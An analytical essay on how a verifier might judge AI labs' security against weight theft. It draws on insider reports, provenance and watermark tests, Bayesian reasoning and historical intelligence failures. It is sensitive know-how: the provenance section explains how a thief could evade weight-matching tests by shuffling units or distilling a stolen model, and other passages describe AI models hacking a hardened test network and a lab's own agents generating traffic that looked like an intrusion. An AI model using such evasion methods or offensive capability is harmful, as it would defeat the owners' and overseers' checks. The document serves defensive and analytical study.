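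Verifiers can compare labs more fairly on evidence they would have obtained whatever the labs chose to publish, such as the state of the labs' internet-facing systems. The published reports are still worth reading for details such as how long detection took, who ignored the warning and what changed afterwards. But publishing a report shouldn't in itself count against a lab, because labs already have reasons to say less. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in the same week that OpenAI published its technical report.

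### What people inside know

A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could let a state steal the company's weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Someone had reported one on the company's internal messaging system, but it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated".

A former employee can describe a specific flaw and how managers reacted to it, which satellite images and job adverts could not reveal, but their knowledge ends on their last day of work. A serving employee would have more recent information but be in far more danger. Either may have a grievance or know only one part of the lab. The host state could also send a false defector with a reassuring story, and a verifier would struggle to detect the lie because it has so few other ways to check.

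An intelligence service might also hope to intercept messages like the one about the unfixed flaw. People discuss problems at work, and a complaint that a flaw remains unfixed is more convincing evidence than a policy of fixing flaws. Interception might also pick up officials telling a lab what to hand over, and few other sources can help establish what access the government has. But encryption hides much of this traffic, and the most sensitive orders may never be written down. Fragments are also easy to misread. An engineer who writes that "anyone could walk off with this" may be describing a real weakness, asking for a bigger budget or joking.

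Insiders know much less about whether a lab has been compromised than about how well it is defended. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, concluded from interviews with lab researchers, executives, intelligence officers, hackers and others that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some of these people may have known of actual thefts. Others may have known only that the defences were poor and assumed that a capable thief would have taken advantage. That assumption is reasonable, but even if many interviewees shared it, their agreement would not be independent evidence of a theft.

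Covert access to the lab's network would give the fullest view of its defences, since a verifier could see who has permission to do what and compare that with the published policy. The verifier would still miss machines that are not connected to the network, and might miss other intruders. A lab that discovered the access could leave it open and plant false files. Getting in would also show that the lab can be penetrated, which complicates the verifier's judgment of its security.

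### Stolen goods

The best evidence that a lab has been compromised is usually found outside the lab. Finding its unpublished weights or internal documents on a foreign intelligence service's computers rules out most innocent explanations. A model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts from a random starting point, so nobody produces the same ones by accident. Weak defences show only that a theft was possible, and odd network traffic might come from a thief, a misconfigured backup or, as at OpenAI, the lab's own agents.

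Smaller traces can help too. Leon Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January, had secret ties to two Chinese technology companies and had applied for a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, according to the security company DTEX (2026). In his application, he described plans to help China build computing infrastructure to an international standard. An intelligence service that could read such applications might have learned, without looking inside Google, that one of its engineers was offering this help.

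Someone found using a lab's model may have had permission. In 2026 the White House learned that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had given access to the entity, which a source close to the company called a global telecom company, and later revoked it. An analyst who saw only that people linked to Beijing were using a restricted American model could easily have reported a theft. The host government might also have passed a model to an ally, which would show that the government had access to it but not that the lab's defences had failed.

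A verifier that finds files stolen from a rival lab learns little about when or how the theft happened. The thief may have bribed someone two years ago, and the lab may have closed that route since. To confirm that a file contains the lab's unpublished weights, the verifier also needs something to compare it with, and it can't ask the lab. Internal documents are easier to confirm, because the verifier can check project names, staff names and unpublished results against other reports, but they are also easier to forge.

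### Stolen weights or imitation?

Often the verifier will see a new model from a suspected thief that behaves much like the lab's own, but won't find the stolen file. Researchers have developed tests for whether one model derives from another, but verifiers will rarely have the conditions under which these tests work well.

The strongest tests compare the weights of both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's interchangeable units, which depends on the random numbers training began with. Models trained separately have their units in unrelated orders, while a copy keeps the original's order even after a good deal of further training. The test shuffles the units in one model many times and measures how closely each shuffled version matches the other model. If the models are independent, the unshuffled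 version will match better than all of 999 shuffled ones only about once in 1,000 tests.

The researchers tried faster versions of this test on 21 models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One related model had gone through further training equal to 37.5 per cent of the original's. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. A thief could defeat the basic test by shuffling the stolen copy's units, so Zhu and colleagues built another that lines the units up again before comparing them. This second test doesn't give an exact probability, but it still recognised copies after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

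These tests classify a model trained on another's outputs as independent, because its training started from different random weights. A match between two models' weights is therefore evidence of copying rather than distillation. But a thief can steal the weights, have the stolen model write a large amount of text, and train a new model on that text. The new model would share no weights with the stolen one, so the tests would classify it as independent.

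A lab can prepare for this by planting a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested one by having watermarked models write continuations of 40,000 short passages and then training a different model on the results. A detector picked up the watermark in about 80 per cent of the new model's texts, against less than 1.5 per cent for models trained on unmarked text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) applies a similar idea to outputs that a lab sells through its public service. If that service uses the same watermarked model, anyone who buys enough answers will collect the same watermark. Detecting it would therefore show which model the new one learned from, but not whether its maker stole the lab's model or paid to use it.

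*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that tests are less reliable when the verifier can only question the suspect model and cannot use its weights. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, show that resemblance between models can be badly misleading. They gave 32 published models 250 prompts and compared the 20 words or word fragments that each model ranked as most likely to come next. The score is the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both, so two lists of 20 with 13 in common score 0.48.

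That was the average for models trained on identical data with no shared weights. Models descended from a common set of weights averaged only 0.39, and unrelated models averaged 0.22. Each of the two higher averages comes from only three pairs, and the gap between them nearly vanishes after a correction for shared vocabulary. Still, a verifier who took the highest score as proof of copying would have accused the wrong developers. The method always ranked a model's true parent among the top two candidates, but in four cases out of five it ranked a relative first.

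Some researchers don't try to distinguish a modified copy of a model from a model distilled from it. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts both as "derived". That is reasonable for a company protecting its business, which objects to both. But a verifier needs to know which happened, because only copying means that the lab's defences failed.

Imitation is also so common that it is the more likely explanation for many resemblances. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct in September. Some resemblances are innocent. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that developers now commonly use distillation to create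 training data.

A resemblance to an unreleased model would be more suspicious, because the public can't query that model. Even then, the resemblance may come from a published sibling model trained on much of the same data. All the better tests need something only the owner has: the unpublished weights, the key to the watermark or, for the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), the order of the model's training examples. The United States can ask Anthropic for these when it suspects a theft from Anthropic, but it can't ask a Chinese lab about a suspected theft, so the tests are close to useless for judging a rival's security unless the rival cooperates or the verifier has already broken in.

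### Who sees more, Washington or Beijing?

Much more public information is available about the security of American labs than of Chinese ones. A Chinese analyst can read incident reports, stock-market filings, court records and interviews with former employees without recruiting anyone. An American analyst gets a better look at the rival's models, because most leading Chinese labs publish them while the leading American labs keep theirs proprietary, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. But a published model reveals very little about how the lab guards its unpublished ones. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public, and that outsiders have limited visibility into them.

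Outsiders can mostly only guess what the two countries' spies can see. According to an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they work closely with a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. The commentary also called security at Western labs "shockingly lax", but that may no longer be true, since most of the hiring and hardening of 2026 came later. The claim about Chinese labs is plausible, but it concerns human agents. American services may compensate through interception and hacking, where they have long experience, though nothing public shows whether they have reached China's leading labs.

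Some signs suggest that American intelligence agencies have poor insight into foreign AI labs. Chinese and Japanese models caught up faster than the agencies had anticipated, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The agencies misjudged what the models could do, which a lab eventually makes public, but a lab's security stays hidden unless it fails. Even after a theft, the thief may be the only one who knows that security failed.

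Beijing can learn a good deal about American labs' security failures from newspapers, whereas Washington would probably have to obtain most comparable facts about Chinese labs in secret. An American judgment is therefore likely to rest on fewer reports, with fewer independent ways to check them, and to be harder to explain in public. Analysts could easily mistake the shortage of reports for evidence of good security, or fill the gaps with suspicion.

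## How far should a report, or silence, change the judgment?

A verifier may receive only a few reports about a rival's lab in a year and hear nothing in between. Bayes' rule gives it a way to decide how much each report, or each stretch of silence, should change its judgment. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the odds, even if it sounds alarming.

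CIA analysts tested Bayes' rule during the Cold War. Zlotnick explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that with the rule, analysts don't have to sum up a whole file in their heads. They take one item at a time, estimate how likely it would be if each hypothesis were true, and combine the estimates by arithmetic.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the verifier starts with a 30 per cent chance that a lab is compromised, before seeing any evidence. Signs of compromise, such as internal documents turning up abroad, appear in 40 per cent of compromised labs and, as false alarms, in 5 per cent of sound ones. A sign is therefore eight times as likely if the lab is compromised. Seeing one raises the odds of compromise from 30:70 to 240:70, which is a chance of about 77 per cent.

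Silence is also evidence, because it is less likely at a compromised lab (60 per cent) than at a sound one (95 per cent). The ratio of the two is 0.63, so silence lowers the chance that a lab is compromised from 30 per cent to about 21 per cent. Counting gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 imaginary labs, 300 are compromised and 700 are sound. Signs appear at 155 labs, of which 120 (about 77 per cent) are compromised. Of the 845 silent labs, 180 (about 21 per cent) are compromised.

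Most real reports are much weaker evidence than the sign in this example. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes CIA studies of possible wars in the 1970s and uses the example of an Israeli finance minister who said the economy was one of "war and scarcity". An imagined analyst thinks the remark 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it is not, so the remark raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 12 per cent. An overheard complaint about a lab's security should usually count for about as little, because people at labs with good security complain too.

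A likelihood ratio can also fall close to one when the verifier learns something else. Zlotnick imagines a large country that has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The troops would be strong evidence of invasion if the alternative were peace, but after weeks of threats the realistic alternative is bullying without an invasion, which would also involve moving troops. At an AI lab, the innocent explanation for odd network traffic may be the lab's own AI agents, as it was at OpenAI in 2026. If such agents produced odd traffic in 30 per cent of sound labs, and it still appeared in 40 per cent of compromised ones, seeing it would raise a 30 per cent chance of compromise to only 36 per cent.

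Some events both reveal something about a lab and change it. A lab that suddenly buys monitoring equipment may have found a spy, or it may be about to make spying harder. Zlotnick faced the same difficulty with President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst working mechanically might have treated the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, although Kennedy meant them to keep missiles away. Zlotnick instead imagined that the odds had been even before the news and asked directly what they should be after it.

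### What silence is worth

The value of silence depends on whether the verifier would have noticed a leak. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) advises analysts to ask what traces a hidden activity would leave and how likely they would be to see them. The 40 per cent in the example might mean that 80 per cent of compromises leave a trace and the verifier notices half of those traces.

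Suppose the lab now hardens itself by encrypting its staff's messages and publishing less about its systems, so that the verifier notices only one trace in eight. Signs then appear in just 10 per cent of compromised labs, but still in 5 per cent of sound ones.

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a sign | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of compromise after a sign | 77% | 46% |
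| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Chance of compromise after silence | 21% | 29% |

Silence now barely changes the judgment, and even a sign of theft leaves the probability close to 50 per cent. A well-guarded lab and a lab with a well-hidden leak both produce silence, so the verifier can't tell them apart by waiting. The hardening may also have made theft rarer. If so, the verifier should start from less than 30 per cent, but because of what it knows about the new defences rather than because of the silence.

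Nobody can measure exactly how many leaks a verifier would notice, so people can choose an estimate that suits their politics. Daley recalls a dispute over cavity decoupling, a way to muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. A politician who dislikes an agreement on AI labs could similarly insist on the 10 per cent figure and dismiss any silence as worthless.

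Treating silence as proof of guilt is a worse mistake. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the "most ominous sign". *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on Read the Sequences, uses the case to show why this reasoning is wrong. If sabotage would have made a plot more likely, its absence must make one less likely, if only slightly. The probabilities after a sign and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original probability. In the invented example, 77 per cent after a sign and 21 per cent after silence average to the original 30. Silence could count against a lab only if sound labs produced more signs than compromised ones, and a verifier who believes that should have to explain why.

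Analysts also tend to overlook what they haven't been shown. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter of a later book by Heuer, describes an experiment in which researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The diagram had seven main branches, including one for "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the other branches, the mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only half as much as they should have to cover the missing cases. An analyst with satellite images and job adverts but no source on a lab's access rules could make the same error. Schweitzer's team sometimes dealt with this by adding a question to the list of evidence about how likely it was that only these events would occur and be seen.

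### One source counted twice

Suppose that two agencies each report a sign of compromise at the same lab. If the reports are independent, the verifier can multiply the odds of compromise by eight for each one, and the chance rises from 77 per cent after the first report to about 96 per cent after the second. If both agencies spoke to the same former employee, the second report adds no evidence and the chance stays at 77 per cent.

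Many cases fall in between. After the first report, a second might arrive in 90 per cent of cases where the lab is compromised and 60 per cent of cases where it is sound, perhaps because the second agency went looking for support for the first report. The second report then has a ratio of 1.5, and the chance that the lab is compromised rises to 84 per cent.

Schweitzer's team told analysts that when several items seemed to overlap, they should rate only one. That works if the analysts can see the overlap. An agency may protect an informant by disguising them differently in each report, and an allied agency may not name its source at all. Someone with access to the sources' identities therefore has to check for duplicates, even if the analysts never learn the names.

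It is easy to overrate reports that agree. Heuer points out that people trust a small amount of consistent evidence more than a larger amount that contains some contradictions. Three matching reports on a Chinese lab may therefore look stronger than 30 mixed reports on an American one, even though all three may come from one person's account.

Analysts also tend either to accept an unreliable report and treat it as certain, or to reject it and forget it. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* gives the example of a report that is 75 per cent likely to be true and that, if true, makes some event 75 per cent likely. Multiplying the two gives 56 per cent, which is a minimum because the event might also happen if the report is false. An analyst who accepted the report outright would put the event at 75 per cent.

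### Planted evidence and welcome evidence

A host state may want a weak lab to look strong, while a third state that wants to wreck an agreement could forge documents to make a sound lab look compromised. If the risk of forgery raised the expected rate of signs at sound labs from 5 to 10 per cent, a sign in the original example, even a genuine one, would lift the chance of compromise to 63 per cent instead of 77.

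Heuer found that deception seldom fails when it reinforces what the target already believes. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that Germany would put more trust in others under British control. The agent gave increasingly blatant signs of working for Britain, but the Germans refused to believe it. A verifier convinced that a rival's labs are careless will be easy to fool with stories of carelessness. A host state that wants to hide a problem may not need forgeries, because analysts often overlook missing evidence.

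Exposing a false report doesn't remove its effect. In one experiment that Heuer cites, researchers gave people made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The participants went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after learning that the scores were made up. Bayes' rule offers a partial remedy, because a verifier that has recorded a likelihood ratio for every report can divide out the ratio for any report whose source proves false. In the example, this returns the 77 per cent to 30.

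Suspicion of deception also needs limits. Almost any evidence can fit a theory that the other side is lying, and Heuer thought this had hampered the CIA's attempts to decide whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. An analyst who proposes deception should have to say what would count against it.

The verifier may also want a particular answer. A government that hopes to leave an agreement, or to justify racing ahead, benefits from evidence that its rival is careless. This can affect even honest analysts, because people judge a report's reliability partly by whether it fits what they already think. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who described missile-like objects near Havana in 1962. Analysts who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba had a reason to doubt the refugees.

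Analysts also sometimes distort their estimates deliberately. Schweitzer's team at first put analysts' names beside their running estimates and found that some adjusted their ratings to reach a result they wanted. The team then removed the names and gave analysts a separate chart for personal hunches, which almost ended the problem. Pressure from above is harder to fix. Curlee (July 2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence staff were learning from firings and cancelled security clearances that only silence would protect their jobs. If that is right, a lack of reports about a lab may partly reflect what analysts are afraid to write.

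### How likely, and how sure

American analysts must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which matches terms for likelihood to ranges of probability. The invented results fall on its scale as follows.

| Term | Probability | Result from the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | |
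| Unlikely | 20–45% | Silence, before hardening (21%) and after it (29%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | A sign at the hardened lab (46%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | One sign (77%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Two partly overlapping reports (84%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | One source counted twice (96%) |

Counting one source twice raises the judgment from "likely" to "almost certain". Hardening the lab made silence nearly worthless as evidence, but the judgment is still "unlikely", so a reader who sees only that word would miss the difference.

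Confidence is meant to describe how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. The 77 per cent, for example, depends on a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the probability would be 90 per cent, and if it were 15 per cent, the probability would be 53 per cent. A verifier that can't narrow that range might still say "likely", but it should have low confidence.

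The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two, but the confusion persists. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, the original 2007 directive never defined confidence levels, agencies used different criteria, and the 2015 revision did not settle the matter. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper describes some combinations of likelihood and confidence as nonsensical, such as calling an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment.

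### A sample judgment

Here is how a verifier might apply these rules to Halden AI, a fictional lab in the fictional state of Norland.

> This assessment uses information as of 1 December 2026 and is due for review by 1 March 2027. Halden would likely stop a well-known criminal group that tried to steal its unpublished model weights, but it is very unlikely to stop a leading state that makes the theft a top priority. We have moderate confidence in both judgments, which rest on purchase records and on a former employee who left in June. We have no information about access rules since then. It is unlikely that an outsider or a disloyal insider now has access to the weights. We have low confidence in this judgment because, although we have seen no stolen material, we can observe only two of the five foreign services most likely to hold it. Norland's government can almost certainly compel Halden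 to hand over its models. We have high confidence in this judgment because the law is public and Halden has obeyed similar orders. There is a roughly even chance that the government already holds a copy, but we have low confidence in this judgment, which rests on one intercepted conversation. We assume that the former employee and the intercepted conversation are genuine and independent of each other. We would raise our estimate of compromise if we found a Halden document in a foreign service's possession, and our estimate of Halden's defences if we found evidence that it had moved its weights to isolated machines.

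A single verdict of "fairly secure" would hide that Halden's own government can take what a criminal probably can't. The last judgment, on government access, is close to an admission of ignorance, but it shows where more collection would help. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

"Unlikely" can also sound more reassuring than it should, because it covers chances of up to 45 per cent. Few governments would accept a risk that high of a dangerous model being stolen. Giving the analysts' actual range beside the word would help.

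### How soon a judgment goes stale

The review date matters because the lab keeps changing after the evidence arrives. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick observed that even an analyst who believed these assurances should have given them less weight as time passed, because governments change their minds. Labs do too, so a policy that was accurate in January is weak evidence about a computing cluster that opened in June.

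Staff turnover has a similar effect. If a lab doubles its workforce in a year, a year-old report on its employees covers at most half the people who now work there. The new hires may include a spy, or a spy may have left and lost access without anyone noticing.

Reassuring judgments about compromise become outdated faster than alarming ones, because an uncompromised lab can be robbed at any time. A well-supported finding of theft stays true, although the stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it. In the first example, silence lowered the chance of compromise to 21 per cent. Suppose that 3 per cent of uncompromised labs become compromised each month, that no compromise ever ends, and that the verifier stops watching. The chance is back to about 30 per cent, where it started, after four months and reaches about 45 per cent after a year.

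Schweitzer's team asked about war within the next 30 days, so evidence soon went out of date. They regularly dropped old items and recalculated using only those from a fixed recent period. A verifier could do the same for lab security, but if it received few reports, it might have little left to calculate from. Schweitzer warns that the method becomes less reliable when information is sparse, because each item then has too much influence.

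A judgment about a lab's defences can go out of date even if nothing at the lab changes, because the lab drops down RAND's scale when attackers improve. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

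By December that looked realistic. Two OpenAI models completed the hardest hacking test set by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, which would also describe an AI lab. Its designers had not planted a flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). FromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that one model broke in on every run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT, the NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

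A simulated network differs from a real lab, and labs can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses. Better hacking also does little to help a thief who relies on bribery. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that every lab became easier to steal from in 2026, but it should distrust any estimate of a lab's resistance to hackers that was made before these results.

A judgment that a lab can stop criminals but not leading states may need review within about half a year, even if the lab's defences don't change, because hacking ability spreads. The AI Security Institute found that recent models with published weights were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download the published models, including criminals who could never have built one.

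## How accurate have such judgments been?

Careful arithmetic is little use if the estimates behind it are usually wrong. Outsiders can seldom check whether they are right, because governments keep both the estimates and the facts secret. In a few cases, though, a defector, an invasion or an invited visit later provided better evidence. Only one of these cases is mainly about how well a rival guarded something dangerous.

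### Russia's nuclear stores

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia held a huge stock of uranium and plutonium and struggled to pay the people guarding it. The US Congress asked the intelligence agencies for a regular public report on the stock's security. The National Intelligence Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002) said that material usable in weapons was held in more than 300 buildings at over 40 facilities. It listed two thefts of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, one of 1.5 kilograms in 1992 and one of 3 kilograms in 1994. Together these come to less than a fifth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The council also judged that "undetected smuggling has occurred", but said it did not know how much.

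The council repeated this judgment in 2004, as Arms Control Wonk's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities* noted. ODNI's *Annual Report to Congress* (2011) repeated it in nearly the same words. By then there was some evidence to check it against, because Georgia had seized highly enriched uranium three times: about 170 grams in 2003, 100 grams in 2006 and 18 grams in 2010. The uranium probably came from Russia, and ODNI took the seizures as a sign that Russia had not recovered everything thieves had stolen.

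The judgment that some smuggling had gone unnoticed was probably right, but it would have been hard to get wrong, since a single later seizure could confirm it and nothing could disprove it. The amount smuggled mattered most, and it was still unknown after nine years. In 2005 a senator asked the CIA's director, Porter Goss, for an assurance that terrorists did not have the missing material, and Goss could not give one.

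Reported improvements were just as hard to interpret. A Russian deputy minister said that reported attempts to steal nuclear material had fallen from 21 between 1991 and 1994 to two between 1995 and 1999. The National Intelligence Council offered three possible reasons, all consistent with the figures: American help had improved security, smuggling had declined, or smugglers had become better at avoiding detection.

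American specialists could see much more than the spies because the US government was paying to improve many of the sites and sent people to check the work. In 2001 US government auditors reported on a building that held weapons-usable material and had a new fence paid for by the United States. Staff routinely left the gate open and unguarded during the day because they found the combination lock too much trouble, a habit that a satellite photograph of the fence would not have revealed.

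These visits were least useful at the most important sites. American officials expected thorough upgrades to cover about 21 per cent of the material by late 2001, or 48 per cent counting quick fixes such as locks and steel cages. Work lagged inside the nuclear weapons complex, which held most of the material a bomb-maker would want, because Russia would not allow direct access. Ten years later, Russia still kept Americans out of plants that temporarily stored warheads. A state that let visitors into an AI lab would probably also show them the least important rooms first.

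Some of the alarming evidence was wrong too. In 2001 the general responsible for Russia's warheads said that the authorities had twice stopped terrorists from scouting weapons stores. In 2007 the general's successor said that an investigation had found only mushroom pickers. The council had attributed the original story to the general without adopting it as its own finding, so it had nothing to withdraw.

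The comparison with AI breaks down because an inventory can reveal stolen uranium but not copied model weights. The United States paid for a computer system to help Russia notice when uranium was missing. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a lab could account for every file it owns and still not know that someone else has them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory, which meant that Moscow was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet doctors took nine years to share information with the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin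 admitted the accident thirteen years after the outbreak.

Western governments still badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme behind the Sverdlovsk accident. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, blames the governments' own decisions. The way the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 left the impression that such weapons did not work, although American tests had shown that they did. Governments then closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. Even after the accident, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Davis had worked on the problem in British defence intelligence and so had some interest in blaming policymakers, but the closure of the desks still supports this explanation.

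The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only when people who had run it left the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network of supposedly civilian laboratories working on weapons. Ken Alibek, a more senior figure, reached the United States in 1992. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports his claim that one plant could make two tons of anthrax a day and the whole country 5,000 tons a year. Nobody has fully confirmed those figures, and defectors have reasons to exaggerate the importance of their old work. But British and American teams that visited four of the sites in 1991 saw equipment that fitted Pasechnik's account, which their hosts denied.

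Before the accident at Sverdlovsk, workers at the military compound had complained about spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Their senior officers knew afterwards what had happened, but nobody told the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, so an intelligence service reading the ministry's messages would have learned nothing at first. A government may know just as little about an AI lab on its own territory, so its officials can believe the reassurances they give in intercepted messages and still be wrong.

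### How big were the Soviet tests?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons of TNT. Because yields are hard to predict, they also agreed that one or two slight breaches a year would not count as a violation. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from distant seismometer readings. Several tests seemed well over the limit, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty.

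The seismometers were accurate, but the analysts had learned to read them in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs a good deal of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that carries the waves much better. Seismologists later fitted a separate formula to each site, where m is the magnitude on the seismic scale, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

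Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore produces a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that number into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit. For years, American analysts corrected for only part of the difference. The CIA changed its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates by about a fifth.

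Two years later the governments checked the methods together. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each team put a cable in the ground close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and the team calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. For the Soviet test, these measurements agreed closely with seismic estimates that properly accounted for the geology. Many seismologists had already concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit, and the experiment mostly confirmed their view. It also helped the governments agree on how to verify the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

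More data would not have corrected the original mistake, because an error of this kind pushes every estimate in the same direction. An analyst with 50 recordings would have been as wrong as one with five, and probably more confident. A verifier that learns what good security looks like from its own country's labs runs the same risk. American companies advertise for security staff and publish policies, so an American analyst might judge a Chinese lab by counting its job adverts. If that lab borrowed its guards from a ministry and published nothing, the analyst would rate it too low every time.

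### Iraq in 2002

Analysts had once underestimated Iraq as well. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme much further along than American intelligence agencies had believed, and many analysts resolved not to be fooled again.

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council judged, with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. It estimated the chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 tonnes, while admitting that it had "little specific information" about it. The council was also highly confident that "we are not detecting portions of these weapons programs". It had used almost the same words about Russian uranium eight months earlier, but there the judgment rested on confirmed thefts. In Iraq's case, the judgment allowed analysts to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes were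 well hidden.

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, calling these "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. American analysts had worked from German reports of his account, which he later admitted inventing.

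The United States invaded the next month and could then search for the weapons directly. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and given up its biological programme by about 1996. The group found some old chemical shells but no stockpile. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

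Official inquiries found several causes, two of which would be easy to repeat when judging an AI lab. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts kept building new judgments on earlier, doubtful ones as if those were certain, the error Heuer had described. The presidential commission found that analysts saw more trucks at suspected chemical sites partly because satellites had started photographing those sites more often. A verifier that becomes suspicious of a lab and watches it more closely will also see more odd things there, even if nothing there has changed.

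Some analysts were right. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which had built centrifuges, said the tubes were poorly suited to this and more likely to be for rockets, which they were. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The estimate recorded both dissents, but its main conclusion followed the majority view.

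### Did American intelligence miss DeepSeek?

The best-known intelligence surprise in AI came from two publicly released models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model the following month, and together they shook the belief that American labs were far ahead. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, argues that the intelligence agencies failed to warn policymakers, citing senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations who said they were surprised. It concedes that much of the agencies' work is classified, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

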